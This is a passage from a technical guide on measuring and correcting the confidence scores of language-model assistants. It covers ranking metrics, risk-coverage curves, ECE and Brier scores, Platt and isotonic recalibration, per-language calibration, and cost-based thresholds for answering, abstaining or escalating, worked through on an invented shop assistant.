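A verifier misses errors that it shares with the first model, and language models' errors are often correlated. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi et al., 2026) tested a check in which other agents challenge an answer with conflicting information. It measured the share of queries on which the system correctly chose between answering and abstaining. By that measure, the invented assistant scores (784 + 80) / 1,000 = 86.4%. Across nine datasets, the check scored 64.8% on gpt-oss-120b, against 60.6% for token probabilities. On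 a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the check did worse than token probabilities, scoring 51.5% against 60.3%.

Their own method did better on both models, at 76.2% and 73.3%. It reconstructs the question from the model's reasoning alone and abstains if the result differs from what the user asked. It is meant to catch sensible answers to a different question, which the other checks can easily miss.

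A checking step can also bring confidence scores closer to the model's real accuracy without making them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), one such step brought the scores closer to real accuracy but lowered the AUC on three of four datasets. Wrong answers with consistent reasoning still scored highly, and the step lowered the scores of some right answers with untidy reasoning.

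### Comparing scores on the same answers

To compare two scores, the company applies both to the same labelled answers. Ten invented answers are too few for a real test, but enough to show the arithmetic. Here they are in order of score, with the coverage and selective error rate that result from setting the threshold at each one:

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
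| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 / 1 = 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0 / 2 = 0% |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 30% | 1 / 3 = 33% |
| 0.90 | Right | 40% | 1 / 4 = 25% |
| 0.86 | Right | 50% | 1 / 5 = 20% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 1 / 6 = 17% |
| 0.74 | Wrong | 70% | 2 / 7 = 29% |
| 0.66 | Right | 80% | 2 / 8 = 25% |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 90% | 3 / 9 = 33% |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 100% | 4 / 10 = 40% |

The AUC is the fraction of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Two right answers score above the wrong answer at 0.93, five score above the one at 0.74, and all six score above each of the other two wrong answers. That makes 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs, so the AUC is 19 / 24 = 0.79.

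The last two columns of the table give the risk-coverage curve, drawn here to the nearest 5%:

```
Selective error rate
40% |                                      *
35% |          *                       *
30% |                          *
25% |              *               *
20% |                  *
15% |                      *
10% |
 5% |
 0% |  *   *
    +-----------------------------------------
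       10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80  90  100
                    Coverage (%)
```

The curve is jagged because there are so few answers. The jump at 30% coverage comes from a single wrong answer with a high confidence score, and the error rate then falls as coverage grows to include more correct answers.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AURC. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this is the average of the selective error rates at all coverages. For the ten answers it is 0.222, and lower is better. Unlike the AUC, it also depends on how often the model is right.

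Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to confident failures. A failure ranked first counts as one error out of one, then one out of two, and so on down the list. In a list of ten, moving a failure from second place to first adds 0.1 to the AURC, but moving one from tenth to ninth adds only about 0.011.

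This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second score ranks the four wrong answers fifth, sixth, seventh and tenth. It orders only 18 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUC is worse, at 0.75. But its AURC is better, at 0.207, because it ranks no wrong answer near the top.

The proposed replacement, the AUGRC, divides the wrong answers released at each threshold by all queries instead of by the queries answered. The resulting area is the average rate of undetected failures over all coverages, and each step up the ranking costs the same. With a for the model's accuracy before any threshold:

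AUGRC = (1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

For the first score this is 5/24 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.13. The rival gets 0.14, so the first score is better by the AUGRC, as it is by the AUC. On real image-classification data, switching from the AURC to the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets. Traub and colleagues also found that many of the most confident "failures" in one dataset were ambiguous or mislabelled images. An outdated reference answer would likewise create false failures in the shop's test, and the AURC would magnify their effect.

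Their criticism is convincing for comparisons over every possible threshold, but a company uses only one or a few. At 40% coverage, the first score has an error rate of 25% and the rival 0%. At 60% coverage, the rates are 17% and 33%. A company that knows roughly how many queries it must answer should compare the curves at that coverage, regardless of the areas under them.

### Which scores rank best on recent models

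Text-based scores matter most to companies that use commercial models, and combining two of them works well. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions. These are the average AUCs, where the combined score is the mean of stated confidence and agreement:

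| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between answers with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either score alone did with eight, at about a quarter of the cost. The combined score is the average of agreement and mean stated confidence. If two answers agree and state confidences of 0.90 and 0.94, the score is (1 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.96. If they disagree, agreement is 0.5 and the score cannot exceed 0.75. Del and colleagues also had the models reread and judge their own reasoning, but this did little better than asking for a confidence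 number with the answer, so the money was better spent on a second sample.

When reasoning models state their confidence, their scores usually rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than scores from similar models without reasoning. Yoon and colleagues compared pairs built from the same base models. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1, which reasons, had an AUC of 0.777, against 0.675 for GLM-4, although their accuracy was almost the same. The advantage disappeared on some multiple-choice tests, such as MMLU-Pro mathematics, where GLM-4 had 0.794 and GLM-Z1 had 0.783. The researchers attribute such reversals to the answer options, which give models without reasoning a clue. Those models often stated 95% when their answer appeared among the options and 85% when it didn't. Tests with free-form answers are a better guide for a shop, because its customers don't supply four options with their questions.

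Other scores do not share this advantage. In Kumaran's tests of four models without reasoning, token probabilities had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated in words had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.65. With reasoning, stated confidence did better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Del and colleagues found that agreement ranked gpt-oss-20b's answers much less well at high reasoning effort than at low effort, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

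AUC can differ as much between models as between confidence scores. Cacioli collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, at 0.806, followed by the open model gpt-oss-120b at 0.800, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.765 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.649. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and a successor can have a higher AUC without its confidence being a better indicator of error. The AUC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with high confidence. On the rest of those questions, the newer model's confidence was barely lower.

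How well a confidence score works also depends on the kind of question. *Why Don't You Know?* used 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without more information. It tested GPT-4.1 and four open models, all now old, and measured how well each score ranked answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. On questions with a single right answer, stated confidence scored 0.611 and semantic entropy 0.589. With several right answers, stated confidence fell to 0.262 and semantic entropy to 0.429. On the vague questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one meaning and answered consistently, so most confidence scores were too high. A customer who asks "How long do I have to return it?" without naming the product creates the same problem.

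Published rankings can therefore narrow the choice, but the company still has to test the candidates on its own queries. It should include a score that takes little compute as a baseline and check that the test contains enough failures. In Cacioli's results for single subject areas, which typically contained about 20 wrong answers per model, the 95% interval for the AUC was about 0.2 wide. The invented assistant's 96 failures would allow a finer comparison, but not one fine enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.85 from one of 0.86.

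## Testing and correcting calibration

A score that ranks answers well can decide which ones to withhold. If the company also wants to use it to predict how many released answers will fail, the numbers themselves have to be right. The invented assistant's scores are too high:

| | Queries | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 800 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.01 |
| Withheld | 200 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.12 |

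### Drawing a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, sort the labelled answers into ranges of confidence, called bins. For each bin, plot the share of right answers against the mean confidence. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. With the threshold as the only boundary between bins, the assistant has two points, marked X:

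```
Share right
100% |                                       X.
 95% |                                    .
 90% |                                .
 85% |                            .
 80% |                        .
 75% |                    .
 70% |                .
 65% |            .
 60% |        .         X
 55% |    .
 50% |.
     +-----------------------------------------
     0.5     0.6     0.7     0.8     0.9     1.0
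                  Mean confidence
```

The withheld answers are clearly below the diagonal, while the released ones look almost perfectly calibrated. But the released answers' mean confidence of 0.99 predicts 800 × 0.01 = 8 failures, and there were 16. Near the top of the scale, a gap too small to see can make the estimated failure rate half the actual rate, so it helps to list predicted and actual failures beside the diagram. It also helps to list the number of answers in each bin, which the diagram doesn't show, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out.

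### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − mean confidence|

For the assistant this is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.032. Three quarters of the total comes from answers that no user sees, so a company that cares about released answers should measure the gap for those answers separately. That gap can be very different from the average. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average error of 0.12 on a task that involved filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. A company that released only answers at that level could use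 GPT-5.2's confidence almost without correction, but not Gemini's.

ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. Suppose the 200 withheld answers consist of 100 with a mean confidence of 0.66, of which 70 are right, and 100 with a mean confidence of 0.78, of which 50 are right. Giving each group its own bin raises the ECE from 0.032 to 0.040, although no score has changed.

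Small samples also push ECE up. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width each time. The ECE should have been zero, but it was consistently well above zero. By chance, the share of right answers in a bin is a little higher or lower than it should be, and ECE counts both as error. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which increases this noise.

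The company can run the same kind of simulation on its own scores. It treats each score as a true probability, draws "right" or "wrong" at random for every answer, calculates the ECE and repeats this a few thousand times. For the assistant's two bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.007 with 1,000 queries and 0.016 with 200. The measured ECE of 0.032 is well above the 1,000-query figure, so chance alone doesn't explain the overconfidence. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes a correction that subtracts an estimate of the chance error.

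Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of scores. This matters when scores cluster near the top, because one equal-range bin can then hold nearly all the answers.

ECE does not measure ranking ability: the constant score of 0.904 from the first section has an ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is harder to satisfy with a constant. It is the average squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

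Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (s − y)²

Lower is better. To simplify the arithmetic, we give each of the assistant's answers the mean score of its bin. A right answer at 0.99 adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.99² = 0.98. The withheld answers, at 0.72, each add 0.28² = 0.078 when right and 0.72² = 0.52 when wrong.

| Score given to the answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.72 (original) | 0.032 | 0.067 |
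| 0.98 and 0.60 (corrected) | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.904 for every answer | 0 | 0.087 |

The Brier score correctly ranks the constant last. But perfectly correcting the assistant's scores lowers the Brier score by only 0.003, because most of it comes from bins that contain both right and wrong answers. *Probability calibration*, a guide in the scikit-learn software library's documentation, warns that a model with worse calibration but better ranking ability can have a lower Brier score.

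ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to rank the calibration of 15 models and named Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, ahead of the more accurate Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scored 0.103 to three decimal places, so their order means little. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The more useful result is that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence.

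### Three ways to correct a score

If the scores are too high or too low, the company can fit a formula that converts them into better probabilities. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both begin by turning the score s into log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). With σ for the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, the corrected score q is:

- Temperature scaling: q = σ(z / T)
- Platt scaling: q = σ(az + b)

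A computer then searches for the T, or the a and b, that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set:

Log loss = −Σ [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

Stated confidence is often exactly 0 or 1. Any score at those values has infinite log-odds, so the software first has to move it slightly toward 0.5.

For the assistant's two bins, the best temperature is about 1.24. It changes 0.99 to 0.976 and 0.72 to 0.68, which reduces the ECE from 0.032 to 0.020. A single temperature can't do better because the withheld answers need a much larger correction than the released ones. Platt scaling has a second parameter, and with a = 0.955 and b = −0.497 it produces 0.98 and 0.60 exactly.

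Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right:

1. Sort the labelled answers from lowest score to highest, and give each right answer the value 1 and each wrong answer 0.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two into a block and give the block their average.
3. Keep merging neighbouring blocks, weighted by size, until the values never fall.
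4. Give each new answer the value of the block that its score falls in.

For the ten answers in the previous section's table, this method gives 0 to the two lowest scores, 0.5 to the next two, 0.75 to the four from 0.81 to 0.93, and 1 to the top two. The value of 1 is unreliable because the calibration set is so small. Two right answers don't show that every future answer with a score of 0.95 will be right.

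| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels needed in one test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 per group | Cannot move a two-way score across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 20 per group | Allows only one smooth shape of correction |
| Isotonic regression | One per block | 80 per group | Overfits small sets and creates ties |

The label counts come from *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which corrected a model's scores separately for several groups of queries. These counts were needed to cut the average ECE by more than 35%, so they are closer to a minimum than a target. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.046, while temperature scaling had levelled off at 0.078. scikit-learn's guide suggests having more than about 1,000 labels before expecting isotonic regression to match or beat Platt scaling.

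The number of failures among the labelled answers matters as much as the total number of labels. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples improved calibration substantially. But 50 random queries to the invented assistant would include about five failures, and probably only one of those would be among the answers it releases. The fitted correction would therefore have almost no information about errors at the top of the scale. To fix this, the company can label extra high-scoring answers, since selecting answers by score doesn't change how often answers with that score are right. It should also hold some labelled answers out of the fitting and calculate the ECE on those.

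Temperature scaling became popular largely through its results on image classifiers. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. That network chose among 100 classes, so a high temperature could lower its confidence almost to 1%. When the model has only a single score for "right or wrong", temperature scaling can't move that score from above 0.5 to below it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-1B stated very high confidence on science questions but was often wrong. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, and that Platt scaling and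 isotonic regression performed similarly. Platt scaling is the sensible default for a company with a few hundred labels and one score per answer.

### Why a correction doesn't improve the ranking

Platt scaling lowers a score of 0.80, the assistant's old threshold, to about 0.70. If the company moves the threshold to 0.70, the assistant releases the same 800 answers as before, including the same 16 failures. If the company leaves the threshold at 0.80, the assistant also withholds every answer that used to score between 0.80 and 0.88. This has the same effect on coverage and the error rate as raising the original threshold to 0.88.

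Any correction that always gives a higher number to a higher score changes the thresholds along the risk-coverage curve but not the curve itself. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) confirmed this on image classifiers in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Temperature scaling improved the ECE substantially but hardly reduced the distance between the actual curve and the curve for a perfect ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because it changed the order of the answers.

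Isotonic regression can remove points from the curve, because answers in the same block get the same score. The ten answers above keep only four thresholds, at 20%, 60%, 80% and 100% coverage, with the same error rates as before. Their AUC appears to rise from 0.79 to 0.88 because ties count as half, but no threshold gives a better set of answers. In *Provable Limits*, Platt scaling kept every distinct confidence level, while isotonic regression reduced the average number from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases only one level remained, so the only choice was to answer everything or nothing.

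Temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence when a model chooses among many options. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.62 against nineteen alternatives at 0.02 each, and another has 0.60 against a single alternative at 0.40. A temperature of 2 lowers these probabilities to 0.23 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting gains as small. To rank answers much better, a correction needs information that the original score lacks, such as the language or topic of the query.

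### Calibration for each language, topic and user group

Suppose the company has corrected the scores, and the 800 released answers now have an average score of 0.98 and 98% are right. Suppose also that 200 of them concern returns, that all 16 failures are among those 200, and that the average score is 0.98 both for returns questions and for the rest. The assistant is then right on only 92% of returns questions and on 100% of the others, so the scores are calibrated overall but not within either group. Customers with returns questions get four times as many failures as the scores predict.

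Language is the best-documented case. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a list, such as whether a request is harmful. They compared 13 languages with English on matching questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points outside English, but confidence fell by only 1.8. For each model they then took the threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English and applied it to the other languages:

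| | English | Tamil, same threshold | Tamil, threshold reset for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of released answers | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Coverage | 85% | 80% | 60% |

The error rate in Tamil doubled even though the models withheld more answers. Resetting the threshold restored accuracy but greatly reduced coverage, because the scores also separated correct from incorrect answers less well in Tamil (AUC 0.853) than in English (0.895). Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 labelled items removed less than a third of the calibration error, reducing the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%.

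The languages with the largest losses also depended on the base model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. A company can't assume that a correction for Tamil will still work after it switches models, even if the two models perform alike in English.

The company should choose subgroups before looking at the results, then compare predicted and actual failures in each, especially among released answers. If 200 answers about returns each score 0.98, it should expect four failures, and 16 would be far too many to be due to chance. With 50 answers, it should expect one failure. Four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so a company that checks 20 such groups has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A fresh sample from the suspicious group will usually show whether the problem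 is real.

Machine-translated test queries understate how much accuracy models lose in other languages. Du and colleagues gave models the same reading questions in human and machine translation. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with the human translations and by 6.2 with a language model's translations. Messages that real customers wrote in those languages are a safer test.

The company may not know which groups to check. Rabanser and Papernot discuss multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated across many subgroups as well as overall. They also discuss a practical test based on it, in which a second model uses the confidence score and other facts about the query to predict whether each answer is right. If the second model predicts failures on new answers better than the score alone does, the score is miscalibrated for some group, and the features the model relies on may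 show which one.

Correcting each group separately can improve the overall ranking, because it can lower the scores of Tamil answers relative to English ones, but it requires enough labels in every group. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, the best multiplier varied between training samples by 3% for one large group and by 29% for a group with only 25 items. For a group that small, the shared correction may be safer, with a higher threshold if failures are serious.

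### What post-training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a task that rewards accurate probabilities. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker confirms (reinforcement learning). Because reinforcement learning generally rewards the answer alone, the model can gain by putting nearly all its probability on one response.

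Early evidence suggested that miscalibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback was easy to repair. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) includes a quick check of a model trained this way. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on several tasks. On a question with two options, that temperature would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then documented that the same kind of training had harmed that model's calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They call the GPT-4 report a notable exception.

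Most later comparisons of open models also found that post-training can worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.137 in total.

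They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 points for P(True) and 18 for a stated percentage. A company can therefore lower its model's confidence at no extra cost by presenting the answer as the user's when it asks for a score. But the test asked about all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would have improved the ECE. The company should check that the change also improves the ECE on the answers its model actually chooses.

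*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for Qwen3. Its post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUC than the base versions, at every size and with three kinds of score. The results may differ partly because one study scored all the options. Different kinds of post-training may also affect calibration differently.

The kind of training seems to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of an older 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning reduced its expected calibration error from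 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning instead reduced the error only to 0.135, mainly because the model became more accurate while remaining overconfident.

Post-training can also change when a score is useful. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They call their subject calibration, but what they measured was how well confidence ranked problems and solutions. They took the score from the model's token probabilities, either before it began to reason or over its completed reasoning:

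| Training | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than random, because it tended to be lower on problems the model later solved than on those it failed. Yet its confidence over completed solutions was the only one of the four that clearly helped to pick right answers. The model is small and two of the four test sets are short competition papers, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or tests. A company should still measure calibration at the point where its rule uses the score, and repeat the test when the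 supplier updates the model.

Outside measurements of 2026's frontier models show both overconfidence and underconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers, of which 82.9% were right. Its stated confidence was between 90% and 100% on every answer, while Claude Fable 5's varied more. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. A correction that lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence to match its accuracy would make Opus 4.6's calibration worse.

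## Setting the threshold from the cost of a wrong answer

So far, nothing justifies the invented assistant's threshold of 0.8. To choose one for a reason, the company must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it earns on average:

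p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0, so the company should release the answer only if this average is above 0, which happens when:

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold t is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the usual statement, in which an error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the threshold is 1 − c.

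An equivalent version rewards abstention instead of penalising errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so both versions lead to the same decisions. If an abstention scores 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

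### The assistant at four penalties

If the assistant answers all 1,000 queries, it gets 904 right and 96 wrong, and scores 904 − 96L. With its threshold, it scores 784 − 16L.

| Penalty L | Break-even probability t | Answer everything | Use the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 904 | 784 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 808 | 768 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 616 | 736 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 640 |

The two policies tie at L = 1.5, where both score 760. They differ only in the 200 withheld answers, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong. Releasing those answers would add 120 − 80L points, which is zero at L = 1.5. The corresponding value of t is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which is also the accuracy of the withheld answers.

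A threshold can beat answering everything and still be too low. At L = 9, an answer needs a 90% chance of being right to be worth giving, but answers that barely pass the assistant's threshold are right about 70% of the time. A somewhat higher threshold would therefore score more than 640.

Benchmarks also set a penalty L for wrong answers, intentionally or not. Accuracy uses L = 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. Artificial Analysis's net score uses L = 1, as does a common training reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this reward fixes the threshold at 0.5. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04. At L = 1, both score below zero, so they do worse than a system that never answers. Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 on AA-Omniscience would fall to about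 43 at L = 3 and −29 at L = 9 if the model gave the same answers.

### Putting a number on L

Real costs come in money or time, and abstaining is rarely free. The general formula is:

L = (value of abstaining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of abstaining)

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, studied software that routes support tickets to departments. A correct routing costs 0, a human sorter costs 1 and a wrong routing costs 5. L is 4 because a wrong routing costs 4 more than abstaining, so the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, reach the same figure more directly, as 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error).

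Gupta's costs are illustrative, but Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated theirs for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying review time by reviewers' hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers it would drive away. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error. The formula above then gives a threshold of only 0.36, because a review is harder to justify when it costs nearly two-thirds as much as the error it might prevent.

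### Choosing a threshold when scores are not calibrated

Chow's rule compares t with a probability, so the score must be accurate enough to put each answer on the correct side of t. If t is 0.8, the decision is the same whether an answer's true probability p of being correct is 0.88 or 0.96. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) shows that putting an answer on the wrong side adds an average loss of (1 + L) × |p − t|, which is small when p is close to t.

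An answer that the assistant scores at exactly 0.8 has only about a 0.7 probability of being correct. If L = 4 and the company compares uncorrected scores with 0.8, each such answer loses an average of 5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.5 points. Correcting the scores first avoids this loss.

In an extreme case from Gupta's test, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, stated a confidence of 1.0 for every ticket when given examples, but was right on only 46%. Anyone who took those scores literally would process every ticket automatically, at an average cost of 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for sending every ticket to a person.

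A company can also skip calibration and choose the threshold directly from labelled answers:

1. Take each score in the labelled set as a possible threshold.
2. Count the right answers (R) and wrong answers (W) that score at or above it.
3. Calculate R − L × W and keep the threshold with the highest total.
4. Measure the result on other labelled queries, because the winning total is partly luck.

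With L = 2, the formula gives t = 0.67. On the ten scored answers used earlier to compare confidence scores, this threshold releases five right answers and two wrong ones, for a total of 5 − 4 = 1. A threshold of 0.81 releases the same five right answers and only one wrong one, for a total of 5 − 2 = 3, which is the highest any threshold gives on these answers.

Gupta did this with a conventional text classifier, using 4,784 labelled tickets to choose among five thresholds and 9,567 others to test the choice. The best threshold was 0.60, although the costs implied 0.80. On the test tickets, it reduced the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472, while a threshold of 0.80 reduced it only to 0.556. The classifier was underconfident, since tickets scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 went to the right department about 85% of the time. A finer search produced a threshold of 0.65, which did slightly worse on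 the test tickets, with an average cost of 0.482, so there is little point in tuning the second decimal place.

### Answering, sending to a person or declining

The shop may also have an employee check a doubtful answer before the customer sees it. Suppose the check costs r points, and the employee passes a share g of right answers and catches a share d of wrong ones. The three actions then earn, on average:

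- Answer: p − (1 − p)L
- Send to a person: pg − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − r
- Decline: 0

Comparing them in pairs gives two thresholds:

- Decline below ((1 − d)L + r) / ((1 − d)L + g)
- Answer above (dL − r) / (dL + 1 − g)

Between the two, the answer goes to the employee. Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, test first or do neither. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the medical version of these formulas, which dates from 1980. With L = 3 and an employee who passes 95% of right answers, the thresholds are:

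| Wrong answers caught | Cost of a check | Decline below | Answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the last row, nothing is worth checking, so the rule goes back to the single threshold of 0.75. Two thresholds are better than one only if r is less than t × (g + d − 1). That limit is 0.64 for the employee who catches 90% of errors and 0.19 for the one who catches 30%.

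A catch rate of 30% is realistic for some work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Suppose the shop has an employee check all 200 withheld answers, and each check takes 0.1 off the score. With the better employee, the assistant's score at L = 3 rises from 736 to 806. With the weaker one, 56 of the 80 wrong answers still reach customers and the score falls to 662, so declining to answer would have been better.

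If the employee ignores the draft and writes a new answer, the value of escalating a query no longer depends on p, so one threshold is enough. If the employee is right 95% of the time and each escalation subtracts 0.3 points, the expected score for escalating at L = 3 is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.5. The assistant should answer when its own expected score is higher, which means p > 0.875, and send all other queries to the employee.

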